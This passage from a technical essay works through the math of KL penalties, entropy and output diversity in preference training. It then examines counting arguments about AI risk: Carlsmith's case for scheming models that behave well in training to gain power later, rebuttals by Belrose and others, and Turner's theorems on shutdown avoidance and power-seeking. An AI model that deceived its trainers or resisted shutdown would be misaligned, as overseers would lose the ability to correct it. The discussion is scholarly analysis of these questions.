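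The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over tokens, so the KL divergence between two policies is too. Averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own answers gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the same text. If it is 0.01 nats at every position, the total is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 10 nats for a 1,000-token answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty on the total is 0.1 for the shorter answer and 1.0 for the longer one.

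At the optimum under a total KL penalty, two answers with equal rewards have the same probability ratio as under the reference model, even if one is ten times as long, so the penalty does not incentivize short answers. It measures how far the policy departs from the reference model, and extra tokens increase it only if the policy departs on those tokens too.

Averaging the penalty over each answer's tokens creates an incentive for longer answers. Suppose a model needs a total divergence of 5 nats from the reference model to produce a correct 100-token answer, or 0.05 nats per token. If it adds 900 tokens on which it matches the reference exactly, the total stays at 5 nats but the average falls to 0.005.

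Dividing the KL penalty by length amounts to using a regularization strength of $\beta/|y|$, so long answers can depart further from the reference model. For the same three answers, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the optimal policy under a total KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the two good answers 50% each. Under an averaged penalty with $\beta = 5$, which is equally strong for a 100-token answer, the optimal policy gives the long good answer 85% and the short one 15%.

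This example keeps the reward at full weight and averages only the penalty. GRPO's published formula averages the KL term and the advantage together over each answer, so length weakens both and leaves the balance between them unchanged within an answer. Summing the reward term while still averaging the KL term would change that balance.

Counting KL per token or per sequence also affects whether a training log shows drift. If answers grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens while KL per token stays at 0.002 nats, the total per sequence rises from 2 to 8 nats. Limits on the reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence, such as the square-root bound described earlier, use the total when the reward applies to the whole answer.

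## Which outputs count as the same

The calculations so far have mostly counted each distinct text as a separate output. But two solutions to a math problem can differ in every sentence and still reach the same answer, by the same method or by different ones. So whether a model has "collapsed" depends on whether we group its outputs by exact wording, final answer, strategy or meaning.

General claims about mode collapse often don't specify which outputs count as the same. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes several problems to preference training: outputs start to sound alike, poems drift towards rhyme even when the request is for unrhymed ones, and models become unable to produce random numbers or simulate diverse populations. These are losses of variety in style, form, answers and opinions, and a model can lose variety in one of these while gaining it in another.

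Suppose a question has two acceptable answers with equal rewards. The model can phrase the first in one way and the second in nine, so there are ten possible strings.

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Entropy over strings | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten strings equally likely | 10% | 90% | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Answers equally likely, nine phrasings of the second | 50% | 50% | 1.79 | 0.69 |
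| Answers equally likely, one phrasing of the second | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If training moves the model from the top row to the bottom row, string entropy falls by more than two thirds while answer entropy more than doubles. A researcher would report a collapse in diversity if they measured wording but a gain if they measured answers.

### Entropy under relabelling and merging

Giving the outputs new names, one for one, leaves entropy as it was, because the probabilities are the same. Merging several strings into one answer is different. Entropy over strings splits into two parts:

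$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{answers}) + \sum_a P(a)\, H(\text{phrasing} \mid a)$$

Merging removes the second part, so it can lower entropy but never raise it. The amount removed differs between policies, so merging can reverse which of two policies has the higher entropy.

An entropy bonus is therefore ambiguous until we specify whether it applies to strings or answers. With equal rewards, maximizing entropy over strings gives the distribution in the top row, with 90% on the second answer. Maximizing entropy over answers gives each answer 50% and leaves the choice of phrasing open, so switching the bonus from one to the other changes the objective.

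If the entropy bonus has weight $\alpha$ and applies to strings, the optimal policy gives an answer with reward $r(a)$ and $n(a)$ phrasings a probability proportional to $n(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes the same effect for procedures that build an object step by step, where $n$ is the number of paths to the object. It notes that longer sequences usually have exponentially more paths and so tend to be sampled far more often. In text, if each position in an answer allows two interchangeable words, a 10-word answer has 1,024 phrasings and a 20-word answer has about a million. At equal reward, the bonus then makes the longer answer 1,024 times as likely as the shorter one.

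The bias disappears if each object has only one path, as *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) explains. A language model meets this condition for token sequences, since each sequence can be written from left to right in only one way, but the bias returns when we group sequences into answers. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) discusses corrections to the reward that remove the bias. In the example, subtracting $\alpha \ln 9$ from the reward of every phrasing of the second answer restores the even split, but for ordinary text nobody knows how many phrasings an answer has.

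### KL under relabelling and merging

KL divergence splits in the same way. For a policy $P$ and a reference $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{strings}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{answers}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \sum_a P(a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

Relabelling outputs one-to-one leaves KL divergence unchanged, because every term in the sum keeps its value. Merging outputs cannot raise KL, because the amount removed is the average divergence within the merged groups, which is never negative. Both facts hold for KL in either direction.

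Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50% and spreads the second answer's share evenly over its nine phrasings. If the rewards are equal, the reference model is the optimum under a KL penalty, so the answers stay even whether KL is computed over strings or over answers. More generally, if the reward depends only on the answer, the two penalties lead to the same distribution over answers. The penalties can still differ for other policies. For example, a policy that keeps the even split but always uses the same phrasing of the second answer has a KL divergence from the reference of 1.10 nats over strings and 0 nats over answers.

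KL has this advantage over entropy because merging strings into answers merges the reference along with the policy. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, and a distribution that is uniform over strings is not uniform over answers. A KL penalty still depends on the choice between strings and answers if that choice shaped the reference model.

Merging phrasings before training can also change the optimum when the reward depends on wording. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one of the second answer's nine phrasings earns 1.2, while every other string earns 1. Training on strings gives the second answer a probability of 63%. If the developer first replaces the nine phrasings' rewards with their average, that probability is 56%.

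### The most likely output

If the first answer has only one phrasing, with a probability of 20%, and the second has nine phrasings that share the other 80% evenly, the most likely string is the first answer, because each phrasing of the second has a probability of only 8.9%. But the second answer is more likely overall, and majority voting, which samples many outputs and returns the most common final answer, would usually return it. The term "mode collapse" is therefore ambiguous, because a mode could be a string or an answer.

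For continuous outputs, such as the force a robot applies, the mode can move without any merging. Let $Y$ follow a standard normal distribution and let $X = e^Y$, which makes $X$ a standard log-normal variable. Converting a probability density from one scale to another multiplies it by the local rate of change between the scales, so the density of $X$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(\ln x)^2/2}$$

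Suppose $Y = \ln X$ has a standard normal distribution. The slope of the log density of $X$ is $-(1 + \ln x)/x$, which is zero at the peak, $x = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The density of $Y$ peaks at 0, which corresponds to $x = 1$. The most likely value of the same random quantity is therefore 0.37 on one scale and 1 on the other, while the median corresponds to $x = 1$ on both scales.

The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. KL divergence does not change, because the conversion factor multiplies both densities and cancels in their ratio.

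### Uncertain tokens and concentrated answers

Developers often monitor entropy per token, which is easy to compute during training. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the entropy of final answers. They sampled 32 responses to each mathematics benchmark problem from models before and after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

| Trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy |
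|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Both models became less certain about the next token and more consistent in their final answers. Three other models lost both token entropy and answer entropy. The two measures can also rank models differently by diversity. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same checkpoint, and Skywork has lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

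The fall in answer entropy may reflect improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues counted wrong and unfinished answers too, so when a problem has one correct answer, a model that finds it more often will usually have lower answer entropy. Their measure also cannot show whether the models still use several methods to reach that answer.

### Diversity after preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured several levels at once. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on human summaries and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and applied three metrics:

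- **Wording**: the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length (EAD).
- **Meaning**: the average distance between numerical representations of the summaries, computed by a model called Sentence-BERT.
- **Logic**: how often sentences from different summaries contradict one another instead of implying one another, as judged by a classifier (NLI).

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced diversity of wording and meaning, but did not meaningfully change the logical measure of diversity. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences on any metric, possibly because the metrics suit short texts. Raising the KL penalty lowered diversity further. The optimum alone cannot easily explain this drop, because under a strong enough penalty the optimum is the fine-tuned model, which is more diverse.

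Kirk and colleagues included poor summaries as well as good ones when they measured diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argued that only variety among adequate outputs is useful. They gave 108 open-ended programming tasks to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models trained in different ways, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same results, however different their code. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged quality and similarity instead.

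The next table shows the change from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, in standard deviations.

| Measure of diversity | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Code structure | −2.43 | – |
| Similarity score, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Meaning, counting quality | +2.49 | +2.76 |

The preference-trained models' programs were less diverse as strings than the fine-tuned models' programs, but more diverse in behaviour. Behavioural diversity rose because far more of the programs ran. Among valid programs alone, those from the preference-trained models were more alike. Suppose 40% of one model's programs are valid, and 90% of the pairs of valid programs differ. For a second model, 90% of programs are valid, and 60% of the valid pairs differ. Two random programs are both valid and different 14% of the time for the first model and 49% for the second,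 even though the second model's valid programs are more alike.

The paper's formula for programs may overstate the gain because it also counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, although it contains only one distinct valid program.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the stages of training more closely. It tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks with 16 outputs per prompt. Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, both went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The table gives the change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

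| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss in diversity came before reinforcement learning. Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but their accuracy on grade-school mathematics was only 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

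During Think's reinforcement-learning stage, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning moved in opposite directions, as in the two-answer example. Diversity of wording fell on nearly all tasks, while diversity of meaning rose on most of them, mainly in code and summarization. Story writing showed the reverse pattern over the whole of Think's training, with diversity of wording rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and diversity of meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of that rise in wording diversity may reflect repetition in the base model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and lower temperatures favour likely tokens and can produce repetitive text.

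They also measured how much of the lost diversity came from removing wrong outputs and how much came from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following format instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems and under 10% on another. The same fall in a diversity score can therefore result mainly from fewer errors on one task and from less variety among correct outputs on another.

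Other recent measurements suggest that post-training reduces variety in open-ended writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) assigns semantic labels to stories that begin "Once upon a time" and computes the entropy of the labels. Instruction-tuned models scored well below their base models, and larger instruction-tuned models mostly scored lower than smaller ones. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares five continuations of the same opening and finds that post-training makes them more alike in style.

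Asking a model for varied outputs may change only their wording. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) finds that prompts for diversity widened the vocabulary of feedback and exercises without substantially changing the mix of instructional forms. Even after attempts to increase diversity, outputs from leading models remained 66% more homogeneous than human work on a measure of word overlap and 27% more homogeneous on a measure of meaning.

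### Strategies defined by how they train

Grouping outputs by final answer ignores the method used, and grouping them by exact string separates trivial rewordings, so some researchers look for a level in between. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy by how solutions respond to training. They use $K_{ij}$, the inner product of the gradients of two solutions' log-probabilities, which appeared earlier in the rule for networks with shared weights. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one raises the probability of the other and both respond almost identically to updates on every other solution. Because "almost identical" is not transitive, Huang and colleagues also require the two solutions to have exactly the same set of near neighbours.

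To check whether these groups correspond to recognizable methods, they had another model classify the method used in correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had much higher $K_{ij}$ than pairs that used different methods.

However, the definition depends on the parameterization. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two solutions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their inner product is 0, so neither solution affects the other. Doubling the unit of the first weight doubles the first entry of each gradient, and the inner product becomes 3. Doubling the unit of the second weight instead makes it −3. The policy is the same in all three cases, but the solutions have no effect on each other in the first, help each other in the second and hinder each other in the third. An inner product based on the Fisher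 metric would avoid this dependence. The dependence is appropriate for plain gradient descent, because the updates also depend on the coordinates, but it means the number of strategies is not a property of the policy alone.

Huang and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a sudden fall in accuracy late in training, which they observed with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. They prove that, under certain conditions on step size and answer length, these algorithms concentrate each prompt's probability on one strategy. They also prove that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and they attribute the fall in accuracy to the conflict between this requirement and the concentration on one strategy.

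The first step seems better supported than the second. A model that solved every problem by one correct method would have perfect accuracy with one strategy per problem. The minimum number of strategies is a total for the whole test set. Ignoring constants and a small correction, it grows as $m N^{P}$, where $N$ is the number of problems, $P$ is the accuracy and each problem has at least $m$ initial strategies. With 500 problems, 70% accuracy and $m = 4$, this is about 310. If strategies for different problems count separately, as the definition implies, one per problem already gives 500. Huang and colleagues note an exception for GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where so many questions share the same four answers that the theorem's condition fails.

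Their remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four methods to the model for each training problem and penalizes uneven growth in the probabilities of correct solutions by each method. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7% on the 2026 AIME competition, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative, and to 48.3% on the 2025 competition, compared with 43.3%. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the penalty appears to matter. Because growth is measured relative to the starting model, the penalty protects the starting balance between methods without requiring them to be equally common.

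### Whether one level is the right one

There is a good case for treating the string level as the correct one, because the distribution over strings determines the distribution at every coarser level. But a single number computed from strings doesn't determine those coarser distributions. In the two-answer example, we can't work out how often the model gives each answer from string entropy alone.

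Outputs can also be counted as the same when they share a meaning, since users care about differences they would notice. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that these differences depend on the task. For example, two riddles should differ in their creative elements, while two solutions to a mathematics problem should differ only in strategy. They sorted tasks into eight types, each with its own definition of "different", and had 22 people judge 105 pairs of responses. Half of the annotators saw the definitions, and their majority verdicts correlated at 0.90 with those of the half who did not.

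Judgments from language models that applied the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of annotators who had not seen the definitions. The correlation was 0.78 for a general measure of meaning and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. This supports choosing the level by task, but the language models did not always do better. In creative writing, the three models scored between 0.67 and 0.87, while the general measure of meaning scored 0.79. The study left out mathematical problem-solving because the annotators lacked the expertise, so it did not test whether people agree on what counts as a different strategy.

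A single request can call for different levels of variation in different parts of the response. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and safe doses should be the same every time, while the range of treatments should be broad. A single diversity score for the whole response would mix variation that helps the person with variation that could cause harm.

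The purpose of the measurement can settle many of these cases. A developer who plans to use majority voting needs to compare final answers and know whether repeated attempts make the same mistake. For a developer generating programs as training data, the programs' behaviour on test inputs matters more than their code style. Someone predicting the next update needs the gradients, because outputs with the same meaning can respond differently to training.

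The reward and any penalty determine which differences between outputs matter for a claim about what an objective incentivizes. A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same reward to every output that reaches that answer, whatever its phrasing or method. If the objective has no penalty or entropy bonus, then on the optimum reading it incentivizes neither variety nor uniformity among those outputs, as in the earlier examples with tied rewards.

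## Arguments that count possible goals or solutions

Some arguments about what training produces rely on counting possibilities. An author may argue that most goals compatible with a training objective are dangerous, or that most reward functions favour gaining power, and infer that training will probably produce a dangerous system. Saying "most" requires a way to compare the sizes of sets. For a finite set, we have to decide which possibilities are distinct, such as whether two outputs with the same meaning count as one or two. For a continuum, we need a measure, which assigns a size to each set of possibilities, and a measure that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another.

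### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Let $d$ be the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint, as a fraction of the radius. The chord is longer than the side exactly when $d < 1/2$.

| How to draw the chord | Uniform coordinate | Chance that $d < 1/2$ |
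|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circumference | $\arccos d$ | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to it | $d$ | 1/2 |
| Pick the midpoint at random inside the circle | $d^2$ | 1/4 |

The paradox is a problem for the principle of indifference, under which we should assign equal probability to outcomes when we have no grounds to prefer any. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, recalls a finite version from the economist John Maynard Keynes. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we merge the last two into "the British Isles", it gives France 1/2.

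Bertrand concluded that his question was badly posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel (2007) sorted later responses into two strategies. The distinction strategy treats the question as several problems, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy treats it as one problem and looks for a further principle that selects one answer. Edwin Jaynes used the well-posing strategy, requiring the answer to stay the same when the circle moves or changes size, which selects 1/2. Shackel argued that neither strategy had succeeded and that the paradox still refuted the principle of indifference.

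Norton keeps the principle of indifference but drops the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that may or may not occur, and in each of its parts. Someone completely ignorant of an AI system's goals would then have no reason to consider dangerous goals more likely than safe ones, however many dangerous ones they could list.

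Symmetry can sometimes determine a probability without selecting a single measure. Norton discusses a glass in which the ratio of water to wine, $x$, lies between 1/2 and 2. If $x$ is uniform, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3. If the ratio of wine to water is uniform, the chance is 2/3. But swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description of the problem unchanged, so we might require a distribution that also stays the same under the swap. Many distributions do, including one proportional to $1/x$, and all of them give 1/2. They still give different probabilities for other events, such as $x$ being below 3/4. Norton warns that a simple problem can also have several symmetries that impose incompatible requirements.

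### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means of gaining power later. Carlsmith, in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, sets out a counting argument for expecting one:

1. Several kinds of model would get high reward in training. Some want what the training rewards, such as gold coins collected during an episode. Some want a close correlate of it, some want the reward itself, and some are schemers.
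2. Each of the non-scheming kinds needs a fairly specific goal.
3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as more paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. This assumes that scheming is a good strategy for achieving such goals, for example because good behaviour protects the goal from further training.
4. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
5. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

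The argument accounts for selection by counting only models that get high reward. It therefore avoids the flaw in the argument that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

Carlsmith calls the direct inference from step 4 to step 5 the "strict counting argument" and doubts it because it treats training as a uniform draw over individual models. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still choose Mexican food because he prefers it. Even an enormous ratio might not matter much. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have over a million steps.

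Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. In this version, there are many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid it. He also notes that the space of goals seems infinite and so needs a measure, although a network on a real computer has only finitely many possible parameter settings.

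### The comparison with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. In this argument, a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only fits its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore more overfitting solutions, so training should produce one.

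Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer to all 992. A function drawn uniformly from this set has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of answering a new problem correctly, yet trained networks generalize. Wider networks can represent more functions, but they usually generalize better than narrow ones.

The architecture can also represent the bad solutions. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers rewarded a classifier for failing on held-out data and found networks with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where chance was 50%. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

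Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies the principle only to variables that explain the others. This version could justify counting goals but not behaviours if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that drove the rest of its behaviour. They argue that such a slot would be inefficient to learn, and that a goal is better understood as a summary of behaviour. They extend the objection to the hazy argument, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

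The comparison is a convincing objection to counting functions uniformly. It gives less support to the 0.1% figure, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is improbable. That figure depends on separate claims about which functions training tends to produce. One such claim is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

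### Counting what training samples

In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that counting arguments should count the ways to implement each function. A simple function leaves many of a network's settings free, so it has more implementations. Suppose 20 binary settings determine what a network does. One general rule needs five set correctly and works whatever the other 15 are, while each of 1,000 ways to memorize the data needs all 20 set correctly. Counting functions favours memorizing by 1,000 to 1, but counting combinations of settings favours the rule by 32,768 to 1,000. A counting argument over settings can therefore predict generalization, which answers the essay's comparison with overfitting.

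We can apply the same count to scheming. Suppose a non-schemer needs $g$ settings to specify the intended goal, while a schemer needs $s$ settings for the extra reasoning that scheming requires but none to specify its goal. In a uniform draw over settings, schemers are $2^{g-s}$ times as common as non-schemers. With $g = 30$ and $s = 20$, they are about 1,000 times as common, and with $s = 40$ they are about one-thousandth as common. A longer list of possible goals increases $g$ but provides no information about $s$.

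Much of the later exchange is in effect about $s$. One defender argued that anyone discussing very capable AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so deception requires little more. The same commenter accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, so training that favours fast solutions would disfavour deception, but thought this effect might be tiny.

Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight possibilities by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The same commenter cited a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right end during training. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes corrected this, although countless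 stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. Defenders of counting arguments answered that any such argument needs a measure over the possibilities, and that AI goals seem to differ from human values under every reasonable measure they can define.

Belrose pressed the point in another discussion, asking, "With respect to which measure though?" Belrose's candidate is the distribution over functions that a network's random initialization produces. A reply based on which goals training tends to produce uses the right kind of measure, but it also makes step 4 an empirical claim, and listing possible goals such as paperclips, staples and happiness does not show how often training would produce a model with any of those goals.

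### Measuring volume in parameter space

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate one such quantity, the "local volume" of the region around a trained network's weights in which behaviour stays nearly the same, judged by average KL divergence on a set of inputs. They move outward from the weights in random directions, record how far they can go in each before the divergence exceeds a threshold, and combine these distances to estimate the volume.

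A simple version of this volume estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because it misses the rare directions in which the region extends furthest. The improved version samples those directions more often by stretching some coordinates and shrinking others, and it corrects for the change. This rescaling preserves total volume, so it affects only the accuracy of the estimate.

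For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from the initialization distribution has a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the region within 0.01 nats of the trained model. Training lowers the loss step by step, so this number does not show that training is unlikely to find such a model. Only the relative volumes of different low-loss regions could matter.

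The choice of measure matters here too. Under a uniform measure over the weights, some regions have infinite volume. For example, if an input pixel is blank in every image, the weight attached to it can take any value without affecting behaviour. Whether a measure is uniform also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Under a measure uniform in the weight itself, a weight is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9, but a measure uniform in the logarithm of the weight makes the first interval 5.9 times as likely.

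Scherlis and Belrose avoid the infinite volumes by measuring a region's volume as its probability under the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights, usually a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a limited range. This distribution is also defined over the ordinary weights, but it describes an actual step in training. If we rewrite the weights and transform the distribution to match, every region keeps its probability. Initializing the network differently would change the volumes, which is appropriate if they are meant to describe a particular procedure.

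Whether volume predicts the result of training is a further question. The strongest version of the "volume hypothesis" says that training samples networks in proportion to their initial probability, weighted by how well they fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines the relative chances of training ending in different low-loss regions, but not where it ends up within a region. They report that overfitted networks occupy smaller regions than networks that generalize well, as the hypothesis predicts. They also cite earlier work in which networks found by guessing weights at random until the training loss was low generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, though only on very simple tasks.

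They suggest that the hypothesis could explain why optimizers such as Adam often generalize worse than plain gradient descent. The natural gradient would be an extreme case because it removes the effect of the map from weights to functions, which may give simple functions their advantage.

Volume measurements could help with the dispute over scheming if researchers had examples of schemers and comparable non-schemers. Even then, a local volume measures only the region around one network, while the argument depends on the total volume of each class. The test inputs would also have to include cases where schemers and non-schemers behave differently. If a schemer and an honest model give the same answers on every test input, their KL divergence on those inputs is zero, so the method would treat them as equivalent.

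### What the power-seeking theorems count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to show that a tendency to seek power need not come from projecting human instincts onto machines. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$, with a discount rate $\gamma$. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

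$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two draws.

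These numbers depend on the distribution. If it always assigns a reward of 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any distribution and consider every version of it that results from permuting the states' rewards. Suppose one state's options contain a copy of another's, meaning that swapping pairs of states can turn the second set of options into part of the first. Then, for every discount rate, at least as many permuted versions give more power to the first state as give more to the second. By a similar theorem, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal if the agent can reach each region only by taking the corresponding action. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compares this to a vote among the permuted distributions that the state with more options cannot lose.

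Suppose an agent can shut down or continue, and continuing lets it settle permanently in state A or state B. Suppose also that training is so good at making agents accept shutdown that shutdown has the highest reward 99% of the time, and A and B have it 0.5% of the time each. Continuing is then optimal 1% of the time. If we swap shutdown's reward with A's or with B's, continuing is optimal 99.5% of the time. Continuing is therefore usually optimal in two of the three versions, as the theorem says, but training nearly always produces an agent that accepts shutdown.

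To turn the vote into a probability, we need a measure that treats the states as interchangeable, as many do. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, continuing is optimal two thirds of the time, whether that distribution is uniform, normal or heavy-tailed. Applying the same strictly increasing transform to all three rewards, such as squaring rewards that are all positive, doesn't change this. The conclusion is much more robust than a claim based on one uniform measure, but it still fails if the process that produces the rewards distinguishes shutdown from the other states.

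More symmetries strengthen the result. In the original toy environment, the agent can settle in four states, one of which is shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that avoiding shutdown maximizes the long-run average reward for at least three quarters of the permutations of any reward function, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

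### Random desires over whole histories

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests a similar idea with a different space of goals. His agent, Sia, has desires about entire ways the world could go, including which choices she makes. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may therefore dislike a world in which she interrupts the calculation to gather resources. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues define outcomes in less detail, which rules out some desires of this kind.

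He grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random. Here, random means that the strength of her desire for each possible world has the same average, is symmetric around that average and is independent of her desires for other worlds. In a one-off decision between any two actions, she is then as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them gives her more resources or keeps her alive.

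The result holds for many distributions, but they must be symmetric. A skewed distribution can bias Sia's choices. Suppose she values each world at 10 with a probability of 10% and at 0 otherwise, and compares one world for certain with an even gamble between two others. She prefers the certain world 9.9% of the time and the gamble 17.1% of the time, and is indifferent otherwise.

Gallow does find three biases. If Sia's desires follow identical normal distributions, she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because a gamble's expected value averages over several worlds and so is less often extreme. In many decisions, she is also more likely to preserve her current desires. Finally, she tends towards actions that leave her more choices later. If she can take prize *a* now or wait and choose among four others, and each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits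 80% of the time.

The last bias agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can accept a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so random desires favour it over safety. A future without humans does not necessarily offer more choices either, because other agents create decisions Sia would not otherwise face. Gallow also stresses that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely.

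### From permutations to predictions

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to using the theorems in an argument for existential catastrophe. One is that the argument needs AI systems to want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems show only that keeping options open tends to be optimal. An agent can have power in Turner and colleagues' sense and use it to benefit people. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results.

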